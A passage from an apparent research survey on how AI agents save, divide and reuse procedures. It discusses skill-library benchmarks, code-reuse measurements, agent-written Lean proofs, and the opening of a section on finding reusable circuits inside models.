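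In another case, telling the agent how to join its skills helped. The task, similar to the expense example, was to read dates and totals from photographed receipts and put them in a workbook. GPT-5.5 in Codex failed all three runs with just the skills. It also failed all three when the researchers added an order of use, and all three when they added a list of stages with goals. It passed all three when their instructions made it save the recognised text and the extracted fields as separate files. In one of those runs, it went back to the saved text, redid the extraction and rebuilt the workbook. People wrote these instructions as well as the skills, so the success gives little evidence about whether an agent would have thought of the intermediate files itself.

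### Timing, feedback and coverage

The studies' results conflict most for Codex with GPT-5.5. With skills it had written itself, it lost 11.3 points in SkillsBench but gained 2.7 in the MUSE-Autoskill study, on largely the same tasks and from a similar starting level. The main known difference is that it wrote the skills before attempting the task in SkillsBench, but based them on a successful attempt in the MUSE-Autoskill study.

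Timing alone can't fully explain the results, because the one-shot skills in SkillLearnBench were also written before any attempt, and they raised success by 20 points. But the solver there succeeded only 10% of the time without skills, so a bad skill could cause few new failures. In SkillsBench, agents already solved 36% to 47% of the tasks without help, and a misleading skill could make them fail some of those.

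An attempt at a task is of little use to an agent writing a procedure unless the agent learns from it. In SkillLearnBench, self-feedback included an attempt but scored less than a point higher than one-shot writing. When the researchers extended self-feedback to four rounds on three tasks, success rose once and then fell sharply, whereas with teacher feedback it kept rising. MUSE-Autoskill had a different source of information, since it left out almost exactly the tasks on which the agent had scored zero. This selection seems to have relied on the grader's verdict, which an agent working on somebody's real expenses would not have.

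Coverage explains how the same system can beat human-written skills by 4 points on 47 tasks but trail them by 6 on all 75. These agents can often write down a procedure for work they sometimes manage already, and the procedure makes them more reliable. They rarely produce one for work they can't do, and for that work the human author may be supplying knowledge rather than a better division of the task. A tester could check this by giving the agent the accountant's facts as unordered notes and having it write the skill from those. If its skill then did as well as the accountant's on new invoices, the agent had lacked the facts, not the ability to form a component.

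## Choosing how much of a task a saved procedure should cover, and in what form

After the expense task, the agent could save one skill for the whole expense report, or separate skills for finding, extracting, converting and filling in. It could write either kind as instructions in ordinary language or as code. The invoice task shares only extraction and conversion with the expense report, so the agent could reuse those two small skills directly, but would have to pick the relevant parts out of the large one. However, small skills give the agent more files to choose from and more connections between skills that can fail, as with the nested dog-breed skills.

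### Whole-task skills and subtask skills

Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, using the same prompt to generate skills of both sizes. They ran eleven models on 417 tasks from AppWorld (a simulation of nine everyday apps), 300 office tasks from OfficeBench and 92 data-analysis tasks from KramaBench.

Their whole-task agent works in an ordinary loop and writes one skill from the complete trajectory. In their subtask agent, the same model plays three roles. A planner names the next subtask, an executor carries it out, and a summariser condenses the result for the next round. This agent writes one skill after each subtask. Both agents can take at most 50 execution steps. The harness gives them up to five saved skills at a time, choosing those whose descriptions most closely match the work.

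In one AppWorld task, the agent had to order all the weightlifting benches in an Amazon cart. The whole-task agent saved a function called place_weightlifting_benches_order, with "weightlifting bench" as its default search term. The subtask agent saved three functions. One logs in and fetches the cart, another removes items that don't match a keyword, and the third places the order with a card that hasn't expired. An agent could reuse any of these in other shopping tasks. But dividing a task doesn't guarantee useful parts. When the subtask agent wrote text instead of code, one of its notes was described as being about placing an order but only explained how to mark the task as complete.

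The table shows average success over the eleven models.

| Benchmark | Whole-task agent: no skills | Text | Code | Subtask agent: no skills | Text | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AppWorld | 10.4% | 9.3% | 6.5% | 14.8% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| OfficeBench | 27.0% | 25.3% | 19.6% | 26.3% | 29.7% | 27.7% |
| KramaBench | 29.0% | 28.1% | 27.8% | 33.3% | 33.7% | 31.9% |
| Average | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

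On average, skills hurt the whole-task agent and helped the subtask agent. The differences are small, and many of the 95% intervals overlap. For the subtask agent, the interval is 22.7% to 27.0% without skills and 24.5% to 28.8% with text skills. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because both conditions use the same tasks. Feng and colleagues reran four of the models with the tasks in a different order. Text skills raised the subtask agent's score by 3.6 points, compared with 3.8 in the original order, and lowered the whole-task agent's score by 1.6 points, compared with 1.3. The direction of the effect seems stable for those models.

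The agents also wrote skills after failed tasks, and these made up 75% to 83% of the library. A library built only from successful tasks might perform better at either size.

To find out whether the skills or the agent made the difference, the researchers gave the subtask agent's library to the whole-task agent, using Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The whole-task agent's success was 9.9 points higher on average than with its own skills, although it retrieved about the same number per task. On AppWorld, the borrowed skills raised success 12.4 points above the level without skills. On the other two benchmarks, they only brought it back to about that level, so the benefit was mostly in avoiding the harm done by the agent's own skills. Smaller skills can evidently help an agent that doesn't divide its own tasks.

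This experiment measures how much dividing a task helps, more than whether agents divide tasks of their own accord. The planner is prompted to break the task into no more than five subgoals, which the harness then runs one at a time. The whole-task agent may write only one skill per task, even if it notices three useful parts. To test whether agents divide tasks unprompted, a tester could let the whole-task agent save as many skills as it liked and see where it put the boundaries.

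The subtask agent also used 1.2 to 2.2 times as many tokens per task as the whole-task agent, depending on the model. It solved fewer tasks than the whole-task agent when the budget of time or computation was small, and overtook it only at moderate budgets.

*FailForge* (2026) found a similar trade-off between fitting one task closely and carrying over to others. Agents retried software problems they had failed to solve, with either a skill or a hint. Hints tailored to the problem being retried turned more failures into successes than skills did. But when the guidance came from another problem in the same codebase, skills kept 59.3% of their benefit, while hints kept only 20.8%.

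How much of a task a skill covers is separate from how abstractly it is written. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) held the knowledge in a set of SkillsBench skills fixed and varied its presentation. Agents succeeded more often when they had a relevant skill, but changing the level of abstraction or adding a worked example had small, uncertain effects that differed between the two models tested.

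### Text and code

On average, text beat code for both whole tasks and subtasks, but one model, GPT-OSS-120B, accounts for much of the loss from whole-task code. Without it, the average loss would be about 2.5 points instead of 4.1. Its AppWorld score fell from 27.3% to 1.0% with whole-task code skills. In 69% of those tasks, it stopped within two steps because it called the saved function once and did nothing more. With subtask code, it stopped that early in only 0.2% of tasks.

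On AppWorld, code skills helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the eleven models, when they covered subtasks but hurt it when they covered whole tasks. As a subtask agent, it solved 68.3% of tasks without skills, 72.4% with text skills and 77.5% with code skills. As a whole-task agent, it solved 68.1% without skills, 58.0% with text and 52.3% with code. Feng and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how well it did with code compared with text. But eleven models, several of which solve almost nothing on AppWorld, are too few to show whether code suits stronger models better.

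The comparison between text and code also depends on how the harness handles each. The harness loads saved functions so that the agent can call them, but the agent's instructions are to treat them as reference material and write its own code. When a new text skill closely resembles an old one, the harness adds any new facts to the old note, but it discards a near-duplicate function, so a text library can accumulate warnings that a code library loses.

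An earlier study, *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), found that an agent succeeded more often with skills saved as code than as text. Its method, Agent Skill Induction, adds a function to the library only after a test run in which the agent calls the function, the call changes the web page, and a model judges that the task succeeded. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on WebArena, the success rate was 32.7% without skills, 36.3% with text skills and 40.4% with these functions.

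The researchers then put the functions in the agent's prompt as reference material without letting it call them. The agent's success rate was 3.7 points lower than when it could call them, partly because it kept trying to call them anyway. Rewriting the same functions as text recovered most of the loss. Code therefore seems most useful when it has been tested and the agent can run it. Even then it may not be worth using, since Hajimiri and colleagues found that newer models did better on WebArena without Agent Skill Induction.

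### Making code more general

Replacing fixed values in code with parameters, which the caller supplies each time, can make the code more general. *Learning and Reusing Policy Decompositions for Hierarchical Generalized Planning with LLM Agents* (Sohrabi, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues at IBM, 2026) describes a system that automates this on AppWorld. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, each usually containing three tasks that differ only in details such as names and amounts. The system writes one program per scenario. Once the program works, the system extracts functions from it and rewrites the program to call them.

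The system also periodically merges similar functions. For example, it might combine login_to_phone and login_to_venmo into login_to_app. It accepts the merged function only if the earlier programs still solve their original tasks with it. This check would catch a merger that lost something the old tasks needed, but it can't show that the merged function will work on an app the system hasn't seen.

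The table shows the share of scenarios in which every task succeeded. The challenge set includes apps, such as Gmail and Amazon, that weren't in the training scenarios.

| Test set | Claude Sonnet 4.6, without → with skills | GPT-OSS-120B, without → with skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, 56 scenarios | 96.4% → 98.2% | 0.0% → 62.5% |
| Challenge, 139 scenarios | 82.0% → 97.8% | 0.7% → 41.0% |

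Claude gained one scenario on the normal set and 22 on the challenge set. GPT-OSS gained more, but both models started with a library that Claude had written. The system got feedback from the benchmark's checker and kept learning during the test, so these scores don't come from a frozen library. The version without skills got the same feedback but couldn't carry anything over from the training scenarios or between test scenarios.

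Sohrabi and colleagues also counted how many scenarios used each function:

| Functions | Used on the normal set | Of these, used in two or more scenarios | Used on the challenge set | Of these, used in two or more scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the starting library, unchanged | 42 | 59.5% | 46 | 58.7% |
| Learned during the test | 203 | 1.5% | 638 | 11.1% |

Of the 203 functions learned and used on the normal set, only about three served more than one scenario. The rest were working, parameterised code, but by this test they were only fragments. By contrast, one function for fetching the user's credentials served every scenario. Functions learned late in the test had fewer chances of reuse, which lowers the figures somewhat. The starting library had also already been through the merging process, and the agents used fewer than a third of its 159 functions.

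### Predicting which skills will transfer

Feng and colleagues propose a utility score that needs only the skills' descriptions and the task instructions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Let cⱼ be a skill's similarity to task j, out of N tasks. The first part of the score is

specificity = Pr[maxⱼ cⱼ ≥ cos(tᵢ, tₖ)],

the probability that the skill is at least as close to its nearest task as two randomly chosen tasks, tᵢ and tₖ, are to each other. The second part is

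abstractness = exp H(softmax(c/τ)) / N, with τ = 0.1.

The softmax turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1, and the small value of τ exaggerates the differences between them. H is the entropy of those shares, which is highest when they are equal. The exponential of H is roughly the number of tasks the skill is relevant to, and dividing by N turns that number into a fraction. Utility is specificity multiplied by abstractness.

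Here is a made-up example with four office tasks, where the similarities between the six possible pairs of tasks are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6:

| Skill | Similarity to the four tasks | Specificity | Abstractness | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare last month's travel expense report | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Extract the amount from a document | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
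| Work carefully and check the result | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The expense-report skill fits one task closely but hardly fits the others, and the advice to work carefully fits every task equally loosely. The extraction skill fits closely and works across several tasks.

To test the score, the researchers ranked tasks by the average utility of the skills the agent retrieved and split the ranking into equal groups. From the lowest group to the highest, the success rate rose from 14.0% to 24.5% for the whole-task agent and from 22.8% to 31.0% for the subtask agent. Across ten groups, the rank correlation between utility and success was 0.98 for the whole-task agent and 0.95 for the subtask agent.

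Those correlations are between group averages, which hide most of the variation among individual tasks. Some of the relationship may also come from differences between the benchmarks, because AppWorld had both the lowest utility scores and the lowest success. The data also don't establish the researchers' suggestion that a skill needs to be both specific and abstract. Adding the specificity and abstractness scores predicted success about as well as multiplying them, and a sum can be high even when one score is low.

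A stronger test was to split each library at its median utility and give the whole-task agent one half at a time. The results below are averages over Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B.

| Benchmark | Whole-task skills: low → high utility | Subtask skills: low → high utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AppWorld | 10.2% → 15.4% | 29.6% → 30.5% |
| OfficeBench | 26.0% → 30.3% | 31.5% → 34.0% |
| KramaBench | 36.9% → 38.3% | 45.8% → 46.7% |

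The high-utility half did better every time, but the differences among subtask skills were small. The score seems more useful for finding bad whole-task skills than for choosing among subtask skills.

Feng and colleagues also measured how widely agents retrieved skills across tasks. They divided each benchmark's tasks, in order, into 50 groups, which makes 1,225 pairs of an earlier and a later group. Transfer density is the share of these pairs in which the agent retrieved a skill from the earlier group while working on the later one.

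The subtask agent had the higher density on all three benchmarks. It also had more skills to retrieve, so the researchers counted how many later groups retrieved each skill. Subtask skills averaged 2.4 groups on AppWorld, 3.4 on OfficeBench and 3.2 on KramaBench, compared with 2.1, 2.9 and 1.4 for whole-task skills. But retrieval counts don't explain why text skills helped more than code skills, because agents retrieved code skills at least as often in five of six comparisons.

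Text similarity can't show whether a procedure is correct. An extract_amount skill that returns the total before tax can have the same description as one that returns the amount due, and the two would then get the same utility score. The score also doesn't reveal a fixed exchange rate in a conversion skill, or that two skills write decimals differently. A tester could use the score to decide which skills to run first, but would still have to run them.

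### Loading a skill or handing it to another agent

Loading a skill adds its instructions to the main agent's context. The harness can instead start a subagent, a separate agent with an empty context. The subagent gets the skill's instructions and whatever input the main agent passes on, does the work, and returns only its final answer.

Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on 64 SkillsBench tasks in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*. They expected subagents to need skills with an explicit contract that defines their input and output. For extract_amount, the input might be one document, and the output might be the amount due as a plain number, with a currency code and a date. The contract makes the interface R part of the skill's description. If the conversion skill had a matching contract, the Danish invoice would no longer cause an error.

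With the benchmark's own skills, which mostly lack contracts, loading the skill worked at least as well as using a subagent for every model. With a new set of step-by-step skills that had contracts, subagents did better, especially with smaller models. Subagents also lost less accuracy as the researchers filled the main agent's context with descriptions of irrelevant tools.

The new skills came from successful runs on the same 64 tasks, so the experiment doesn't test whether they transfer to new tasks. The new skills differ from the benchmark's skills in content as well as in having contracts. To isolate the effect of the contracts, a tester could run the new skills with and without the lines that specify inputs and outputs.

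Subagents also used substantially more tokens in total, because the main agent has to repeat information each one needs. But on over 80% of tasks with GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, they reduced the longest context any single agent had to read. The comparison didn't hold the amount of computation equal, so extra computation may explain part of the gain in accuracy.

For short tasks, combining the work in one context can be the better choice. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, replaced teams of three or four agents with one GPT-4o-mini call that used their roles as skills. This used 54% fewer tokens on average, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +4 points. The teams had used fewer than 4,400 tokens per task, so there was little risk of overloading the context. On the programming benchmark, accuracy measured only whether the code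 had valid syntax.

Li also tested how well models choose from libraries of 5 to 200 skills. Accuracy held steady up to a certain size and then dropped sharply, and mistakes were more likely when skills had similar descriptions. This is a disadvantage of dividing tasks too finely. An agent with a separate extraction skill for each of ten document types may pick the wrong skill more often than an agent with one skill that takes the document type as a parameter.

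### Mixing sizes

*Adaptive Skill Granularity for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent choose the size of each saved procedure as it works, based on the state of the task and feedback from tests. The only evidence for this approach so far is a pilot study.

*SkillLens* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) stores skills at four levels, from general policies down to single operations. When a retrieved skill only partly fits the task, a verifier can accept it, rewrite it, skip it, or break it into smaller parts and make the same choice for each. Given the expense-report skill for the invoice task, the verifier could skip the mailbox search, keep the currency conversion and rewrite the extraction.

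With GPT-5.2 on ALFWorld, the reported success rate rose from 45.00% without skills to 51.31% with them. But 51.31% is the average of the success rates for six kinds of task, while 45.00% is the share of all tasks solved. The results for the six kinds are consistent with a total of 140 tasks, of which the agent solved 63 without skills and 70 with them. The share solved with skills is therefore 50.0%, and the gain of seven tasks could be due to chance.

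The savings in computation are clearer. On a benchmark for locating software bugs, the system used 16.4 million tokens to update its skills when it rewrote only the parts that didn't fit. Rewriting the larger skill as a whole took 78.4 million, and rewriting all its parts took 115.5 million. Accuracy was broadly similar across the three methods.

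## Measuring reuse in large bodies of code and formal proof

An agent that writes software produces parts it could reuse even when it has no skill library. Each function has clear boundaries because the code specifies its name, inputs and return value, and a tester can automatically list which functions call which. However, passing tests can hide duplication. Suppose an accounting program already has an extract_amount function for receipts, and an agent writes a second one for invoices. Both pass their tests, but both mistake the total before tax for the amount due. Whoever later finds the error has to fix it in both functions and may miss the second copy.

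### How RepoReuse works

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoReuse, a benchmark that measures whether coding agents reuse existing code. It has 75 chains of five tasks in five widely used Python libraries. In each task, the agent must write a new file with three functions. It starts every task in a fresh session, but its earlier files stay in place, so by the last task the library contains about 12 functions that the agent wrote.

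The researchers mapped the calls between each library's functions to decide what the agent should reuse. The model GPT-5.6 Sol then picked related functions from the map and wrote a task with a reference solution that calls them. From the second task on, the reference solution also calls functions from earlier tasks. The task description never names the library functions, so the agent has to find them, but it lists the interfaces of the agent's own earlier functions and encourages the agent to reuse them.

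The functions that the reference solution calls are the targets. There are three main measures:

- Recall is the share of targets of which the agent read at least one line during the current task.
- Reuse is the share of targets that the agent's new code calls. Ten calls count the same as one, so a loop can't inflate the figure.
- Redundancy is the share of chains in which the agent has re-implemented at least one target so far. This means that its code doesn't call the target but does call at least 80% of the functions that the target itself calls. Only targets that call three or more functions count, leaving out Python's built-in ones.

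For example, if extract_amount calls five functions and the agent's new code calls four of those but not extract_amount, the agent has re-implemented it. This measure misses rewrites that call different functions.

Ma and colleagues ran four models in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. The first offers only a command line, while the second has separate tools for searching, reading and editing files.

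| Harness and model | Library functions read | Library functions reused | Own functions reused | Tasks with all tests passed | Chains with redundancy by task 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.7% | 62.8% | 71.1% | 48.8% | 60.0% |
| mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 61.4% | 68.8% | 84.2% | 66.4% | 33.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.7-plus | 36.2% | 48.9% | 67.7% | 27.7% | 57.3% |
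| mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5.3 | 47.2% | 55.3% | 71.7% | 44.3% | 58.7% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42.3% | 61.6% | 67.0% | 44.5% | 52.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 61.4% | 75.7% | 86.4% | 72.3% | 25.3% |
| OpenCode, Qwen3.7-plus | 35.1% | 50.5% | 67.8% | 30.4% | 69.3% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 56.1% | 73.7% | 44.3% | 50.7% |

### Not finding a function, or finding it and rewriting it

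Agents often never open the library functions they need, but they almost always open the functions they wrote themselves. Every combination of model and harness read at least 98.9% of its own earlier targets but reused only 67% to 86% of them.

In one chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function that centres a column of numbers within categories. The next task asked for summaries of centred values and listed that function. The agent read the function in full, then rewrote its logic in a 262-line file. The reference solution needed 68 lines because it called the function. The agent's version passed all ten tests. The interface may partly explain the rewrite, because the benchmark had required the earlier function to return its results as plain tuples, which the new code would have had to unpack.

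These averages over the eight combinations show how behaviour changed along a chain:

| | First task | Last task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Library functions read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Library functions reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Own functions reused | 83.9% (task 2) | 69.1% |
| Chains with redundancy so far | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Agents read far fewer library functions by the end but reused almost as many. In the last task, they called at least a quarter of the library targets without reading them in that session. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents picked up these calls from their own earlier code. Calling functions without reading them is risky here because the tasks depend on conventions that agents can learn only from the source. But an agent should be able to use a good component without rereading it, so low recall isn't a failure in itself.

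A chain counts as redundant from its first re-implementation onward, so the share of redundant chains can rise even if agents re-implement things at a constant rate. If agents re-implemented something in 13.8% of chains at every task, independently of earlier tasks, 1 − 0.862⁵ = 52% of chains would be redundant after five tasks. The observed 50.8% is therefore not evidence that agents duplicate more as the work goes on.

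Agents' declining reuse of their own functions is better evidence of a decline, but it has other possible causes. The list of earlier functions grows from three to about 12, so choosing the right one gets harder. Some of those functions are also wrong, since agents passed every test on only 28% to 72% of tasks, and it is sensible to rewrite a faulty function. A tester could check whether faulty functions are a cause by replacing the agent's earlier files with correct ones and seeing whether reuse recovers.

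With Qwen3.7-plus running in OpenCode, Ma and colleagues also varied the information in the task description about the model's earlier functions. The files stayed in the library throughout.

| Information in the task description | Own functions reused | Tasks with all tests passed | Chains with redundancy by task 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.0% | 30.4% | 89.3% |
| Interfaces | 67.8% | 30.4% | 69.3% |
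| Complete source code | 29.2% | 27.7% | 94.7% |

Giving the agent a short description of each function's interface more than doubled reuse, while giving it the complete source code didn't help. However, only the note with the interfaces included encouragement to reuse those functions, which may explain some of the difference. Agents with the interface list also explored less, and they reused 50.5% of the library targets, compared with 58.9% for agents with no information. Almost none of this shows up in the test results.

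### Extending the same program round after round

RepoReuse specifies which functions to write, so it sets many of the boundaries between parts. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) leaves those decisions to the agent. Its 36 problems contain 196 checkpoints, and at each one an agent extends its own program to meet a new specification. One problem starts with a search tool for Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then more complex search patterns, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that separates the language-specific code at the start has much less to rewrite later.

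The researchers measure verbosity, which is the share of lines that are either structural copies of other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. They also measure erosion, which shows how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function f has a mass of

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f),

where SLOC is its number of lines of source code and CC is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a 100-line function with a complexity of 20 has a mass of 200. If the only other functions are two of 16 lines, each with a complexity of 5, they have a mass of 20 each, and erosion is 200/240, or 0.83. High erosion suggests that the agent keeps adding to one large function instead of dividing the work.

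Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Structural duplication grew by 96%, while the density of lines matching the wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%, so copying accounts for nearly all of the growth in verbosity. In one program, Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 to 240 lines. The model handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches and never moved the shared logic into a separate function.

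No model solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 passed the most checkpoints, 14.8%, and also had the lowest verbosity and erosion. That doesn't show that tidier code caused its success, because a more capable model may both write tidier code and pass more checkpoints. Telling agents to avoid wasteful code cut GPT-5.5's verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21 and its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but GPT-5.5 then passed only 9.2% of checkpoints. The code still usually got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

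Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 Python projects on GitHub:

| | Agents | GitHub projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Increase in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Increase in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

Comparing growth rates is unfair to the agents, because each of their steps is a checkpoint that adds a whole feature, while a step in a GitHub project is one of up to 30 sampled versions and may change very little. The wasteful patterns also come partly from code that agents had written. The difference in overall levels is more convincing, though these programs are small and were written quickly, and models have improved since.

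### Theorems as parts

Formal proof has stricter interfaces than software. In the language Lean, an author states a theorem exactly, and a program checks every step of its proof. Later proofs can then use the theorem without anyone rereading its proof. Lean also rejects a proof that uses a theorem without meeting its conditions, so an error like the one with the Danish invoices can't occur between two theorems. Lean can't check whether a theorem is useful or whether its statement means what the author intended.

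*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that lets many agents divide a proof among themselves. The platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. A proof can import other theorems, even ones that nobody has proved yet, and each unproved import becomes a task that any agent can take. Once every import has a proof, the platform marks the theorem that depends on them as proved. Agents are instructed to search for an existing theorem before stating a new one, and contributors earn credit when other proofs import their statements.

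In one project, an agent built on a statement that lacked a boundary condition. A second agent disproved the statement, and the first agent then published a corrected version that completed that part of the proof.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used a harness based on Prove2Me to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that it took 11 days. Earlier attempts without Prove2Me had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped coordinating well. The harness evidently mattered, although the switch to Prove2Me wasn't a controlled experiment and the final proof kept some of the earlier code.

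The agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them, or 97%. This high rate of use doesn't measure reuse, because it would be the same if each theorem were used to prove exactly one other theorem.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes an assessment in which Claude counts the duplication in the proof files. The files contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas in addition to the 29,511 theorems. Roughly two in five theorem statements in these files repeat a statement in another file word for word. About a fifth of all lines are copies of declarations from elsewhere, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Claude attributes this to agents proving each of the 29,511 theorems in isolation.

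A lemma that 300 proofs need is clearly a useful part, but the agents never turned it into a shared one. Copying it from an existing file would count as direct reuse, though it would leave 300 copies to maintain, while writing it again each time would not count as reuse. The finished files look identical either way, so only the agents' trajectories can show which they did.

Agents did build on earlier work in some cases. On the tenth day, Claude took just over two hours to finish a step that another agent had expected to take weeks. Claude wrote that this was mostly because one of its earlier proofs contained the hard part in another form, which would be soft reuse. But Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they don't show how often agents reused earlier work.

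### Counting reuse in a dependency graph

Anthropic's two accounts don't report how many proofs use each theorem, but the company has released the full proof, so anyone can count. The tester draws an arrow from each theorem to every theorem that its proof uses directly. If dᵢ proofs use theorem i, then the theorem has been reused dᵢ − 1 times, the same definition that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues applied to LEGO-Prover's mostly single-use lemmas. When every theorem contributes to one final goal, the total is

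Σ(dᵢ − 1) = E − (N − 1),

where the sum leaves out the goal, E is the number of arrows and N is the number of theorems, including the goal. Suppose a goal depends on theorems A, B and C, and each of those depends on D:

| | Theorems | Arrows | Reuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and C share D | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| The agent proving C writes its own copy of D | 6 | 6 | 1 |

For Fermat's Last Theorem, N is 29,511. The graph must therefore have at least 29,510 arrows, and each further arrow is one reuse.

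The total can hide a very uneven distribution, so the tester should also report the share of theorems that more than one proof uses. Counting indirect dependants would be misleading, because in a long chain where each theorem is used only to prove the next, the first theorem would have many dependants without being reused. The tester should draw arrows only for theorems that the finished proof refers to, because a file can import a theorem and never use it.

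A few other choices affect what the count means:

- Theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main community library, need a separate count. They correspond to the library functions in RepoReuse, and the agents' theorems to the agent's own functions.
- Reuse in distant parts of the proof is stronger evidence than reuse in neighbouring steps. A lemma that serves both Mazur's theorem and Ribet's theorem, two major steps towards Fermat's, has worked in two quite different settings.
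- A trivial lemma can have hundreds of uses. Multiplying dᵢ − 1 by the length of the lemma's proof gives a rough idea of how much work the reuse saved, in the spirit of DreamCoder's compression rule.
- Missed reuse is the number of copies of a statement beyond the first. Matching the text will overlook reworded copies. It can also pair statements that look the same but refer to different definitions, so Lean should confirm that each one follows from the other.

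The same counts for Mathlib would provide a human baseline. Without one, it is hard to say how bad it is that a fifth of the lines are copies.

Large projects can also postpone the work of making their parts reusable. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) had thousands of agents translate textbooks into Lean, on a schedule that accounted for dependencies. According to slides from Meta (2026), the resulting library covers 26 textbooks and contains more than 45,000 declarations. The slides list turning the code into reusable infrastructure as a next step.

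### Who divided the proofs

In the Fermat project, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasional comments on priorities. Claude agents wrote, checked and proved the other statements. But the mathematics follows a published version of Andrew Wiles's proof, which already divides the argument into major theorems. The opening follows a plan from a project at Imperial College London, and the agents adapted 106 files from that project and another one.

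The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician with a grant to do the same work says the result reveals nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. The same distinction applies to how the work was divided. Mathematicians had already worked out the structure of the proof, but the agents must have drawn most of the boundaries among the 29,511 theorems themselves, because Wiles's original proof is only 129 pages long.

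The company Axiom Math had its agents translate the Stacks Project, an online mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. An Axiom employee told Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, that the company imposed a partial hierarchy and agents found their own tasks within it. Here too, the Stacks Project already consisted of separate results that build on one another.

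These projects show that agents can coordinate through thousands of precisely stated parts and build several layers on top of them, but they are weaker evidence that agents can find the main divisions of a problem. To measure the agents' contribution, a tester could match their theorems to the numbered results in the published sources, then count reuse separately for matched and unmatched theorems. Frequent reuse of unmatched theorems would show that the agents had found general parts that the published proof doesn't name. A harder test would give the agents the same proof as continuous text, without headings or numbered lemmas, and compare which theorems are used in several proofs.

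## Looking for components inside the model, and training for them

An agent may have reusable parts even if it duplicates code and never opens its saved skills. Suppose it ignores its skill library and writes separate conversion code for the expense and invoice tasks. Each program looks up the rate for the document's date, multiplies and rounds to cents. The agent may hold a conversion routine in its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and write it out again each time, in which case a count of library use would miss it.

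The similarity of the two programs isn't enough to show that one routine produced both, because the tasks require the same thing. To find out, a researcher has to look inside the model.

### How to look for a subtask inside a model

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a long list of numbers, the model's internal activity at that point, and adds to it. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Researchers use several methods to look for subtasks in this activity:

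- They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activity whether the agent is extracting or converting.
- They identify the heads that matter for conversion in one task and check whether the same heads matter in another. A group of parts that together produce a behaviour is a circuit.
- They disable those parts, or overwrite their output with output from another run. If the parts hold the conversion routine, conversion should change and extraction should not.

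A probe can show that a model's activity contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, gave five small models one-line requests, such as a request to ship a draft addressed to Sam. The models often asked which draft the user meant even when only one fit. In four of the five models, a probe correctly detected from the model's activity that the request was clear, but changing that signal had no effect on whether the model asked. Changing a different signal, which predicted whether the model would ask or act, turned 72–100% of the needless questions into correct actions in each of the five models. Random changes did so in at most one case out of 74.

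### Circuits that serve more than one task

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) is an early study of shared circuits. It compares two tasks with one-word answers in GPT-2 Medium, a small model by today's standards. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and should answer "Matthew". In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one of them. In both tasks, the model must pick one of several words in the text and copy it.

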